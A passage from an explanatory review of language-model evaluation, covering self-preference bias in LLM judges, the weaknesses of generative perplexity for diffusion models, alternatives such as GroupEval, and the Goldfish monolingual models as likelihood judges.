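Self-recognition was a better predictor. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then grouped the judge's own answers by its reply. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the answers that the judge recognised and 0.72 for those it didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). The LiveCodeBench ratio also differed by length. Across all twelve judges, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest. Long programs may be both easier to recognise and harder to check, so these results don't isolate a cause.

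### Answers from the same family

Using a different model from the same developer does not solve the problem. Pombal and colleagues calculated a second ratio using answers from related models instead of the judge's own. The table gives both ratios for some judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | Ratio for its own answers | Ratio for its relatives' answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 |
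| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 |

GPT-5 marked 38% of its own failed tests as passes, compared with an average of 1.9% for models from other families. The study included only two OpenAI models, so each one's family ratio reflects only how it judged the other. GPT-oss-120B missed failures in GPT-5's code even more often than in its own. The effect is far from universal. On HealthBench, the two Llama 4 judges were harder on themselves and each other than on models from other families, with ratios between 0.71 and 0.80.

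*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with human grades as the standard. The benchmark tests code-switching, or alternating between languages in the same text. Twelve models wrote Chinese stories with some English in them. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded the stories without being told which model had written each one. Three bilingual people graded 180 of the short stories and 144 of the long ones. The researchers subtracted the average human grade from each of the two models' grades, and checked whether the difference was larger for the model's own stories.

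A judge was clearly more generous to its own stories than to other models' stories in only one of the four combinations of judge and story length. On the short stories, GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.36 points more generous to its own, on a 20-point scale. Compared with how it scored models outside the GPT family, it was 0.45 points more generous to its own stories and 0.52 points more generous to those of two other GPT models. The difference between the two figures is well within the margin of error, which is wide because the sample contained only 15 of the judge's own stories. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore favoured stories from its own family, but there is no sign that it favoured its own stories over those of the other GPT models.

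The bias did not change the ranking of the twelve models, which stayed the same when the researchers dropped the GPT judge's scores for all stories by GPT models. The DeepSeek judge alone produced almost the same ranking. A bias of half a point matters more when the models' scores are close or when the only judge belongs to one of the competing families.

### When one model creates and grades the test

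A model can also influence a test by writing its questions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for the code-switching benchmark. In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of writing a test from the effect of grading it. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each translate into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish.

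In one setting, a model wrote 200 texts per language for all three models to translate, and MetricX, a separate translation metric, graded the translations. In another, the same model both wrote the texts and graded the translations. In a third, the model only graded the translations, and the source texts came from FLORES-200, a human-written test set.

The researchers converted the grades for each text into ranks from 1 (best) to 3. A model's self-bias is its average rank when it runs the test minus its average rank when the other two models run it. A negative number means the model ranks better on its own test.

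| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Grades translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |

All nine figures are negative, so both roles gave the model an advantage. Xu and colleagues conclude that combining the roles amplifies the bias. The combined bias was larger than the bias from writing the texts alone, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it was smaller than the bias from grading alone. The grading-only row uses different texts, so it isn't strictly comparable.

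The measured self-preference is probably exaggerated, because the other two models, whose rankings serve as the standard, also favour themselves. Suppose three equally good models each give themselves an average rank of 1.8 and the others 2.1. Each should have an average rank of 2, so each overrates itself by 0.2, but the measure gives 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3.

A model may gain an advantage from writing the texts partly because its texts are similar to one another. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even though the prompts asked for varied topics. Gemini repeated itself heavily in 22.3% of its texts. Its self-bias was −0.250 on its 50 most varied texts per language and −0.400 on the 50 least varied. The difference was small for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

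The bias mostly disappeared for translation from English into Bemba and Aymara. When a model both wrote the English texts and graded the translations, its self-bias was always between −0.15 and 0.15, and four of the six figures were positive. Translation in this direction is closer to the example of the Swahili paragraph, because the text to be graded is in the less common language. But the three models could agree about the Bemba and all be wrong, and these figures don't measure whether prompted judges grade all languages equally well.

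### Whether the answers are simply better

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a paper on judges that handle images as well as text, raises this objection to a study that only asks a model to compare its own text with another model's. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of quality. The translation study used the other models' opinions to measure quality, which helps only if those opinions are sound.

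Human grades, like those in the code-switching benchmark, are a better control if they are reliable. Criteria that a program can check are better still. On LiveCodeBench and IFEval, a program identifies the failed answers and the ratio counts only those, so a generator can't raise its ratio by giving more correct answers.

However, GPT-5 passed 94% of the tests on LiveCodeBench, so its remaining mistakes may have been subtle and harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to miss the failure in its own code as in Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely as in Qwen3 235B's. Each comparison rests on fewer than 250 tests, so the sizes of these ratios are uncertain, but both intervals lie well above 1. On HealthBench, differences in quality explained more of the effect. When the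 researchers compared each judge only with generators of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38 and Qwen3 235B's from 1.12 to 0.95.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a similar control. A judge that can't solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. The paper therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

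Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges score selections instead of generated text to keep writing style from affecting the scores. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they showed no self-preference and slightly favoured others' selections. When the selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, whether or not the labels were true. Evaluators should therefore hide the generators' names, though this isn't always enough with written text. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured short stories by GPT models without seeing any names.

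Even a well-controlled ratio doesn't show that a judge is responding to authorship. A model that misreads a programming problem may write faulty code, then misread the problem the same way when grading the code, and so pass it without recognising it as its own. Whether or not a judge recognises its own work, the evaluator needs one that doesn't share the generator's errors.

### What an independent judge requires

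The judge must at least have different weights from the generator. The family results show that it should also come from a different family, which usually means a different developer. The translation study gives some evidence that judges agree more when none of them is related to the models being judged. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each favoured themselves over the other two, but on Bemba they all ranked three open models from other developers in the same order.

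Models from different families can still be similar. In the 2023 study, T5 judges preferred BART models trained on the same summaries as they were. Developers also train models on text written by other developers' models, and Pombal and colleagues cite work showing that a judge can favour models trained on its own output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judge panels in which no judge scores its own answers, cites further evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

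A panel of judges from several families reduces the problem, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from five families on LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.15 to 4.18. Part of what remained came from mistakes the judges shared. On criteria that every generator failed, the correct verdict is always "fail", so judges can agree beyond chance only by missing the same failures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement on these criteria was 0.15 for LiveCodeBench and 0.31 for IFEval, although the IFEval figure covers only 60 criteria.

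The judge's training data should therefore differ from the generator's as far as possible, and in particular should not include the generator's output. This also applies to likelihood judges, because the more closely a judge's probabilities match the generator's, the closer its score comes to the generator's entropy.

This requirement is hard to check because many developers don't publish their training data. It is also hard to meet, because most models are trained on overlapping web text. The overlap is probably greatest in languages with little text online. Any two models that can write Swahili, for example, probably learned it from much of the same material.

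## GPT-2 as an outside judge of diffusion language models

Researchers usually use GPT-2 to score the English output of diffusion language models, a newer kind of text generator. GPT-2 has different weights from these models, comes from a different developer and generates text in a different way, and English text is plentiful. This case therefore shows how well an outside likelihood judge can work under good conditions.

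### Why diffusion models need an outside judge

A diffusion language model starts from noise and turns it into text step by step. In the most common version, the noise is a row of blanks, and the model fills in several of them at each step, in any position. This can be faster than writing one token at a time from left to right, since a text of 1,000 tokens may need only 64 steps, but it makes the probability of a text very hard to calculate. A left-to-right model builds a text in only one order, so the text's probability is a single product. A diffusion model can reach the same text by many routes, so the probability is a sum over all of them, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the text.

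Developers therefore publish an upper limit on the model's surprisal instead of its exact value. The gap between the two is unknown and differs from model to model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) construct examples in *Open CDLM*, a benchmark for diffusion models, to show that these limits can't rank models. If model A has a limit of 2 and model B a limit of 3, the true values might be 1 and 2.5, which makes A better, or 1.9 and 0.5, which makes B better. However, if a diffusion model's upper limit is below the exact surprisal of a left-to-right model on the same text, the diffusion model is the better predictor.

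Generative perplexity avoids the problem because it needs only samples. The diffusion model generates perhaps a thousand texts, and GPT-2 Large scores them. GPT-2 is an old model, but researchers usually train small diffusion models on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. *Generative Frontiers* argues that this makes GPT-2 a reasonable stand-in for the text the generators should imitate. Real OpenWebText passages have a perplexity of about 15 to 17 under GPT-2 Large.

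In *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on texts with wrong words as well as blanks, so that the models would learn to correct their own mistakes. One model corrected "Mexico City is the largest city in France" by replacing "France" with "Mexico". Since a model makes these revisions according to its own probabilities, a better score from the same model would prove little, and an outside judge can provide stronger evidence. Under Google's Gemma 2 9B, perplexity levelled off at around 200 without the revisions and fell below 100 with them. The revisions worked best at settings that favour probable tokens, which lowers perplexity anyway. But a model trained only on blanks changed just as many tokens in the same way without improving, so the settings probably don't explain the whole gain. Von Rütte and colleagues acknowledge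 that the metric has many flaws and use it only for relative comparisons.

Generative perplexity also correlates somewhat with human ratings. For *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, nine people made a total of 300 comparisons between pairs of 35-word openings from twelve trained models and from real text. The published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.66 between the models' generative perplexity and their human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.67 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the prompted judge that the paper recommends. The sample is small, and 35 words are too few to show whether a long text repeats itself or whether a model keeps writing the same text.

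### The best score goes to a single text

The expected score of a generator q under a judge r is an average of surprisals, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. If x* is the text with the highest probability under r, then

Σ q(x) × [−log r(x)] ≥ −log r(x*)

A generator reaches this minimum by writing x* every time. A generator that imitates the judge perfectly scores worse, because its average surprisal is the judge's entropy, H(r), which is higher than the minimum unless the judge assigns all texts equal probability. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* also shows that the score improves steadily as a generator collapses toward always writing x*. If the imitator writes x* instead of a fresh sample a tenth of the time, its score moves a tenth of the way from H(r) to the minimum.

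The expected score is the generator's entropy plus the divergence KL(q || r), as shown earlier. Collapse reduces the entropy to zero and increases the divergence, but by less than the entropy falls.

The divergence penalises missing variety only slightly. Suppose a judge assigns half its probability to news stories and half to recipes, and both are equally surprising on average. A generator writes only news, with the same relative probabilities as the judge. Each news story is then twice as probable under the generator as under the judge, so the divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, which is 0.001 bits per token for a text of 1,000 tokens. The generator's entropy is also 1 bit lower than the judge's, which cancels the divergence, so its total score is the same as if it had written recipes too.

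A held-out test averages over human texts. If half of those texts are recipes, the same news-only generator assigns them zero probability, and its perplexity is infinite. A model that assigned recipes a tiny but non-zero probability would have a finite perplexity, but every recipe in the test would still raise it.

Subtracting the generator's entropy from its score would remove the reward for collapse, but nobody can measure that entropy from a realistic number of samples. If 1,024 samples are all different, the simplest estimate is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, whether the generator can write a million different texts or a trillion. Even if the exact entropy were known, subtracting it would leave KL(q || r), which barely penalises the generator for leaving out recipes.

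### Repetition under an outside judge

A generator can also improve its score by repeating itself within a text, even if it writes a different text each time, because an outside judge predicts copied passages as easily as the generator does.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (June 2026) shows how much this matters. Conditioning means making a model write about a chosen concept, such as carrots, or avoid something, such as toxic language. The study used ordinary left-to-right models to generate text and OLMo2-13B to judge it, so the results don't depend on GPT-2's age or on anything peculiar to diffusion. In the earlier examples, the repetitive text had a perplexity of 4.29, while the well-formed question about a carrot's sound had a perplexity of 50.31.

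The study then compared average perplexity with average fluency across 48 combinations of model and conditioning method. A larger OLMo model graded fluency from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed fairly well with the researchers' own on about 1,200 texts. The rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. Some methods made the models repeat the target word, which lowered both perplexity and fluency. Others produced elaborate, original sentences that were fluent but had high perplexity.

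A much simpler measure, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It worked because repetition was the main fault in these texts, but a random list of words would also get a perfect ratio if none appeared twice.

Researchers who work on diffusion models use a similar check. They calculate the entropy of the token frequencies in each text, then average it over all the texts. Papers on diffusion models report this within-sample entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is 0 for a text that repeats one token and 6.93 for a text of 1,024 different tokens. Real OpenWebText passages average about 5.4, so papers tend to present a low generative perplexity as a good result if within-sample entropy stays near that value.

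### Nonsense that passes both checks

*Hacking Generative Perplexity*, first posted in June 2026, tested this pair of measures with four generators that require no training. They produce text using only token and phrase frequencies from the training text, without using GPT-2.

- Periodic lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then starts again from the top until it reaches 1,024 tokens. Its output is the same every time.
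- Mirror draws 512 random tokens from the 5,000 most common, weighted by frequency, and then repeats the whole sequence once.
- Phrase bank strings together random five-token phrases from the 5,000 most common.
- Top-64 draws every token at random from the 64 most common, again weighted by frequency.

The table compares them with real text and three trained models, using figures from the paper's October 2026 revision. Plaid and MDLM are diffusion models. The last column is MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of real ones and has a best possible score of 1.

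| Source | Generative perplexity | Within-sample entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

Periodic had a lower perplexity than all but one of the twelve trained models in the comparison, and the highest within-sample entropy of all. GPT-2 can copy the list from the second pass onwards, which probably explains most of the low perplexity. Shorter lists, which repeat more often, had even lower perplexities, between 4.73 and 7.14. These are far below the perplexity of real text, yet the lists' within-sample entropies were still in the range of the trained models. Top-64 also had a lower perplexity than MDLM, but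 it can be detected by its low entropy.

Within-sample entropy fails here because it ignores token order, so a shuffled article gets the same value as the original. It is also computed on each text separately, so it can't show whether the texts differ from one another.

One possible fix is to measure variety at each position across samples, for example by collecting the tenth token of every text and calculating the entropy of those tokens. This detects Periodic, whose tenth token is always the same, but not Mirror, whose tokens vary from sample to sample at every position. When the researchers used this measure to correct generative perplexity, Mirror got a better corrected score than any trained diffusion model.

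Coherent text can also produce misleading scores. Jiang and colleagues replaced 512 real OpenWebText passages with copies of one of them, the passage with the lowest perplexity among those with above-average within-sample entropy. Perplexity fell from 15.14 to 6.43, and entropy rose from 5.443 to 5.735 nats. A generator that could write only this passage would look better than real text on both measures.

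They also showed that averaging can hide two faults at once. Of 512 texts, 205 were repetitive and had too little within-sample entropy, while 307 consisted of unrelated fragments and had too much. The average entropy was 5.437 nats, almost exactly that of real text, and perplexity was 25% lower.

Some trained models show the same pattern as these artificial cases. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, the diffusion model CoBit-M had the lowest perplexity of the trained models, 19.3, and a normal within-sample entropy of 5.39. But its samples were much too similar to one another. On a measure of overlapping word sequences between samples, where identical texts score 1, CoBit-M scored 0.545 and real text 0.050. It also had the worst average rank of the trained models on six measures of distance from real text. Another model, ELF-B, repeated itself more within each text as it took more steps.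 With enough steps, both models had a lower perplexity than real text, but their samples moved further from real text on one of the six measures.

### Why two or three texts are enough

Two results from late 2026 prove that the problem is not specific to these generators. In both proofs, each possible text is a point on a graph, with its average surprisal on one axis and its within-sample entropy on the other. A generator's scores are weighted averages of its texts' scores, so the generator is also a point on the graph, somewhere among the points for its texts.

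In September, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) proved in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* that, for any required level of within-sample entropy, a generator can reach the lowest possible perplexity by alternating between at most two texts in the right proportions. If each text is plotted as a point by its two scores, every generator lies on or inside a rubber band stretched around the points, and the best trade-offs lie on the band. The band is made of straight edges, and any point on an edge can be reached by mixing the two texts at its ends.

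The November result, by Jiang and colleagues, covers ordinary scores as well as the best ones. For any generator whose texts all have the same length, another generator can match its perplexity and within-sample entropy exactly while writing at most three of its texts. The proof starts with a generator that writes more than three texts and shifts probability among them, keeping the total probability and the two average scores fixed. This is always possible because there are more than three probabilities to adjust and only three quantities to preserve. The shift continues until one text's probability reaches zero, and repeating it leaves at most three texts. The resulting generator has an entropy of at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits for a whole text, however varied the original was.

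More samples don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same two averages. A better judge doesn't help either, because the September proof holds for any two scores that evaluators give to texts one at a time, including grades from a prompted judge or a person. Someone who reads one excellent text and gives it full marks can't tell that the generator can write nothing else.

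### Comparing models at the same entropy

Generative perplexity is also very sensitive to how a model samples its tokens. Temperature is commonly adjusted, and values below 1 make probable tokens more probable, which lowers both the entropy of the output and its perplexity. *Generative Frontiers* calculates that if the entropy per token falls by 0.3 nats and the divergence from the judge stays the same, perplexity falls by 26%, because it is multiplied by e to the power −0.3. In the paper, the ranking of three diffusion models (MDLM, Duo and CANDI) changed across three sets of temperatures, although none of the settings produced obviously degenerate text.

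The precision of the random numbers used to generate text also affects perplexity. Amin and colleagues ran the same copy of MDLM at the same temperature for 1,024 steps, and perplexity was 107.1 with 64-bit random numbers and 42.5 with 32-bit ones. The 32-bit numbers are too coarse for the sampler to pick very improbable tokens as often as it should, so the output is more predictable. This probably explains why *Hacking Generative Perplexity* reports a perplexity of 110.5 for MDLM while Jiang and colleagues report 42.25.

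*Generative Frontiers* proposes comparing curves instead of single scores. The evaluator runs each model at many temperatures and plots perplexity against within-sample entropy, which gives a curve called the model's generative frontier. Two models can be compared at the same entropy or at the same perplexity. If one has a lower perplexity at every level of entropy, the paper concludes that it is closer to the judge's distribution throughout. No model won overall in the paper's own comparison. Duo had the lowest perplexity at the entropy of real text, while CANDI had the highest entropy at the perplexity of real text.

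This is a clear improvement on comparing models at whatever temperature their developers chose, but it assumes that within-sample entropy ranks generators in the same order as true entropy does. That assumption is plausible when only the temperature of an ordinary model changes, but it is false for Periodic, which has the highest within-sample entropy in its table and a true entropy of zero. The September result also applies to frontiers, so a generator that repeats two well-chosen texts could match or beat any model at a given entropy.

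### Grading groups of texts

An evaluator has to read several texts together to detect repetition across them. Amin and colleagues propose GroupEval, in which a prompted judge reads eight texts from the same generator. The default judge is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The judge grades each text's readability, coherence and substance, and checks for degenerate writing such as loops. It also sorts the usable texts into categories that differ meaningfully in topic, purpose or structure, so stories that differ only in their names belong to the same category.

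The quality score is the average grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The diversity score also runs from 0 to 10:

diversity = 10 × (share of usable texts) × (entropy of the category shares) / log 8

Eight versions of the same story score 0, and eight different texts score 10. Four copies each of two texts score 3.3, because the entropy is log 2, a third of log 8. This is the highest score possible for a generator that can write only two texts.

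The researchers used the method to check whether MDLM's lower-perplexity output was better or merely more repetitive. They compared its standard settings with a temperature of 0.9 and 32-bit random numbers, which they chose before any grading. Each table cell gives the result for the standard settings, then for the new ones.

| Steps | Perplexity | Within-sample entropy (nats) | Quality | Diversity |
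|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 → 102.2 | 5.79 → 5.35 | 3.85 → 4.36 | 6.00 → 7.57 |
| 64 | 154.9 → 41.3 | 5.71 → 5.27 | 4.69 → 5.00 | 8.28 → 8.79 |
| 256 | 115.5 → 28.1 | 5.66 → 5.13 | 4.92 → 5.99 | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 → 21.8 | 5.63 → 5.01 | 5.15 → 5.47 | 8.07 → 8.75 |

Quality and diversity both rose as perplexity fell, but perplexity greatly exaggerated the improvement. At 1,024 steps it fell by 80%, while quality rose by a third of a point out of 10. Within-sample entropy was misleading, since it fell while the content became more varied. At 16 steps, the content was more varied partly because fewer texts were unusable. Four other prompted judges also rated quality higher with the new settings at every number of steps, although 7 of the 20 differences could be due to chance.

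The opposite happened with DiDi-Instruct, a newer model trained to write well in few steps. In eight comparisons, its perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's. It was lower every time under both GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B-Base, a much newer and larger model, so the result wasn't specific to GPT-2. But GroupEval's default judge gave MDLM a higher quality score in seven comparisons and the same score in the eighth, and MDLM had a higher diversity score in all eight. At 16 steps with the new settings, the diversity scores were 6.6 for MDLM and 2.0 for DiDi-Instruct. When the researchers read DiDi-Instruct's texts, they found that it often repeated whole passages of sensible sentences, which would lower perplexity without necessarily reducing within-sample entropy by much.

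Each model contributed only 40 texts to each comparison, and nobody has thoroughly checked GroupEval's grades against human ones. A prompted judge also has its own biases. Still, GroupEval is sensitive to the failure that perplexity misses, and it scores quality and diversity separately, so a generator can't make up for repetition by writing one very good text.

Another approach is to compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, as MAUVE does. Jiang and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, Kernel Text Discrepancy, which uses GPT-2's internal activations to calculate the similarity between pairs of texts. The score is the average similarity among real texts plus the average among generated texts, minus twice the average between the two groups. Copies of one passage raise the score because they are as similar to one another as possible. In a test with 1,024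 texts, such copies scored 1.020, while a second set of real texts scored 0.000.

These comparisons don't reward collapse, but they depend on how they represent the texts. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* reports that one generator moved from second place to ninth when a different model turned the texts into numbers. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If a generator makes a serious mistake in one text out of 1,000, a sample of 512 texts has a 60% chance of containing no examples of it. The evaluator also needs a large collection of human texts of the right kind, which is easy to find for English web pages but not for many other languages.

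## The Goldfish models: one small model per language

GPT-2 was trained mainly on English, so it can't be used to judge Swahili text. Goldfish appears to be the largest public set of similar models for other languages. It contains 1,154 small models for 350 languages, each trained on text in one language. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024), a team at the University of California San Diego, first described the models in *Goldfish*. The final version of the paper, published in May 2026, adds a grammar test and reports that 215 of the languages had no public monolingual model before. The team made the models for research on languages with little text online and for comparisons between languages, but anyone can download one and use it as a likelihood judge.

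The suite meets most of the requirements for an independent judge. Chang and colleagues trained every model from scratch on text collected by 2024, so the training data contains nothing written by generators released since. But much of that text came from public web crawls and Wikipedia, which most generators were probably trained on too.

### Data and training

The team merged three existing collections of web text and more specialised sources, such as Lingala song lyrics and the Inuktitut records of Nunavut's legislature. They removed repeated passages and dropped languages with less than 5 MB of text. Each of the remaining 350 is a language in a particular script, so Serbian counts twice, once in Cyrillic and once in Latin letters.

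The models come in four standard sizes of training set, measured in equivalent English text.

| Training text | Approximate English tokens | Languages | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 1 million | 350 | 39 million |
| 10 MB | 2 million | 288 | 39 million |
| 100 MB | 20 million | 166 | 125 million |
| 1 GB | 200 million | 83 | 125 million |

The 267 languages with less than 1 GB of available text also have a model trained on all of it, which is usually the best one to use as a judge. Swahili has the full 1 GB. Tok Pisin, an official language of Papua New Guinea, has 16.6 MB, and Cornish has 6.3 MB. More than half of the languages have less than 100 MB.

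All the models use the GPT-2 design and went through their training text ten times. They take at most 512 tokens at once, so an evaluator has to score longer texts in pieces. According to the model card for Goldfish's *tpi_latn_5mb*, the smallest Tok Pisin model, users should put a special start marker before the text for best results. Without the marker, a text could look more surprising than it is.

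Each model has its own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of up to about 50,000 tokens learned from the model's language. In a multilingual model, all the languages share one vocabulary, which often splits words in the smaller languages into many pieces. A dedicated tokenizer can keep more of the common words whole. But because the tokenizers differ, per-token scores from two Goldfish models aren't comparable.

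### Byte premiums

The same content takes up different amounts of storage in different languages. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in any other script takes two or more. Without a correction, two 100 MB training sets could hold very different amounts of content.

*A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) defines a language's byte premium as the number of bytes it needs for some content, divided by the number English needs for the same content. Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so a training set would need 4.34 GB of Georgian to match 1 GB of English. Swahili has a premium of 1.26, so its largest Goldfish model was trained on about 1.26 GB of text, the equivalent of 1 GB of English.

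A language's premium depends on how many characters a text needs as well as how many bytes each character takes. Chinese characters take three bytes each, but a text needs so few of them that simplified Chinese has a premium of 0.94.

The researchers calculated premiums from parallel text, which has the same content in two or more languages. Even 100 lines per pair of languages gave nearly the same results as a much larger sample. Where no parallel text exists, they split the premium into two factors:

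byte premium = (bytes per character ÷ bytes per character in English) × (characters needed ÷ characters English needs)

Any sample of the language is enough to calculate its bytes per character. A statistical model estimates how many characters the language needs relative to English, using features such as the type of script and how varied the characters are. The premium is the product of the two, so a language that uses three bytes per character but needs only 0.8 times as many characters as English has a premium of about 2.4.

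These estimates have a typical error of 0.26 for languages in common scripts and 0.59 for those in rare scripts. If a language's true premium is 2 and the estimate is 2.59, its 100 MB training set holds the equivalent of about 130 MB. This error is small compared with the 200-fold difference between the largest and smallest training sets in the suite.

It is less clear whether adjusted sizes are a better guide than raw sizes to how much a model has learned. Arnett and colleagues found that adjusted sizes better predicted multilingual models' performance across languages, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

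### Predicting translated sentences

A judge needs to know the language, and the most basic test of this is how well it predicts text that people wrote. Chang and colleagues used FLORES-200, a collection of more than 2,000 sentences translated into 204 languages. They cut each sentence in half by its number of characters and measured how well a model predicted the second half after reading the first:

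score = average over sentences of −log P(second half | first half)

The paper calls this log-perplexity, but it is the total surprisal of the second half of the sentence, not an average per token, so it doesn't depend on how many tokens a model splits the text into. The first half gives a multilingual model context for identifying the language. Scoring whole sentences would penalise it for uncertainty about the language, which a monolingual model doesn't have.

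The team compared the Goldfish models with XGLM (in two sizes), BLOOM and MaLA-500, which are open multilingual models from 2022 to 2024 with 4.5 to 10 billion parameters. For each language, they used the Goldfish model with the most training text. Both the first and published versions of the paper report that the Goldfish models had lower scores than all of the comparison models on 98 of the 204 languages.

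The next table gives the average scores for the 100 FLORES languages that both XGLM 4.5B and MaLA-500 cover. It also includes a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the one before it. Lower scores are better.

| Largest Goldfish training set | Languages | Goldfish | XGLM 4.5B | MaLA-500 | Bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 73 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 112.3 |
| 100 MB | 22 | 102.7 | 143.9 | 121.7 | 132.6 |
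| 5 or 10 MB | 5 | 130.5 | 183.1 | 135.0 | 148.3 |

In the languages with the most text, Goldfish scored only 2% lower than XGLM 4.5B. In the middle group it scored 29% lower, apparently mainly because the large models were trained on so little text in those languages. For example, BLOOM's 1.61 TB of training data contained 0.07 MB of Akan, a Ghanaian language with about 8 million speakers. The Akan Goldfish model was trained on the equivalent of nearly 50 MB.

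A bigram model predicts each token from only the one before it. Even so, bigram models trained on the Goldfish data predicted ordinary sentences better than XGLM 4.5B in 24 of 102 languages, and better than BLOOM in 20 of 46. The Goldfish models beat the bigram models in all 202 languages tested.

XGLM 7.5B, which concentrates on 30 languages with fairly plentiful text, scored better than Goldfish on 28 of them, so the Goldfish results don't show that a monolingual model is better in principle. The comparison models are also old, so the results are weak evidence of how Goldfish compares with current multilingual models.

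Some FLORES languages have no Goldfish model, so the team used the model for the closest related language in the same script, such as Hindi for Awadhi. The team kept FLORES out of the training data, but copies could still have come in with the web text. The published version includes a search of the training text for the first ten tokens of each FLORES sentence. For 98% of languages, fewer than ten sentences turned up. But there were 7,155 matches in Samoan and 371 in Central Kanuri in Arabic script, so the scores for those two probably reflect some memorisation.

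### Telling correct sentences from incorrect ones

Minimal pairs test grammar more directly, since the two sentences differ in only one feature.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 128,000 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. A program made each pair by taking a real sentence with grammatical annotations and changing the verb so that it no longer agreed with its subject, as in "the boys walks".

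In the 70 languages with a Goldfish model, Goldfish gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 93.8% of cases on average. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 93.2% on the same languages and Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 92.6%, although they have over 200 and over 500 times as many parameters. (The Goldfish models have 125 million parameters, though the paper's text gives 500 million.) Goldfish was significantly better than every other model in 14 languages, Gemma in three and Llama in two. In English the order was reversed, with Llama at 99.0%, Gemma at 98.6% and Goldfish at 96.4%.

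Chang and colleagues ran their own test of Goldfish on MultiBLiMP and reported a much lower average, 78.8% over 74 languages. The set-ups differed, but neither paper explains such a large gap. Both found that Goldfish did better than the large multilingual models in the comparison, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the averages.

Jumelet and colleagues also found that models made more mistakes on a pair when the tokenizer split the correct verb into more pieces than the incorrect one. The models were less reliable, too, on sentences to which they gave a low probability overall. Both effects were similar in Goldfish and the large models. A judge is therefore likely to be least reliable on unusual writing, where its scores are high anyway.

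A newer benchmark, *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), tests a rarer feature of grammar. Words such as "ever" and "anymore" usually need a negation, a question or something similar elsewhere in the sentence. Standard English allows "She doesn't smoke anymore" but not "She smokes anymore". The benchmark has 12,866 such sentence pairs in 33 languages, made mostly by removing or replacing the negation in real sentences.

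The Goldfish models trained on 1 GB averaged 94.8%, and those trained on 100 MB averaged 86.5%. The twelve multilingual models in the study, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, averaged 92.0%. The 1 GB Goldfish models were about level with Llama 3.1 70B (94.6%) and behind Gemma 3 12B (96.5%), Apertus 70B (96.8%) and Gemma 3 27B (97.9%). All twelve multilingual models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better.

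The averages conceal large differences between languages. Some examples:

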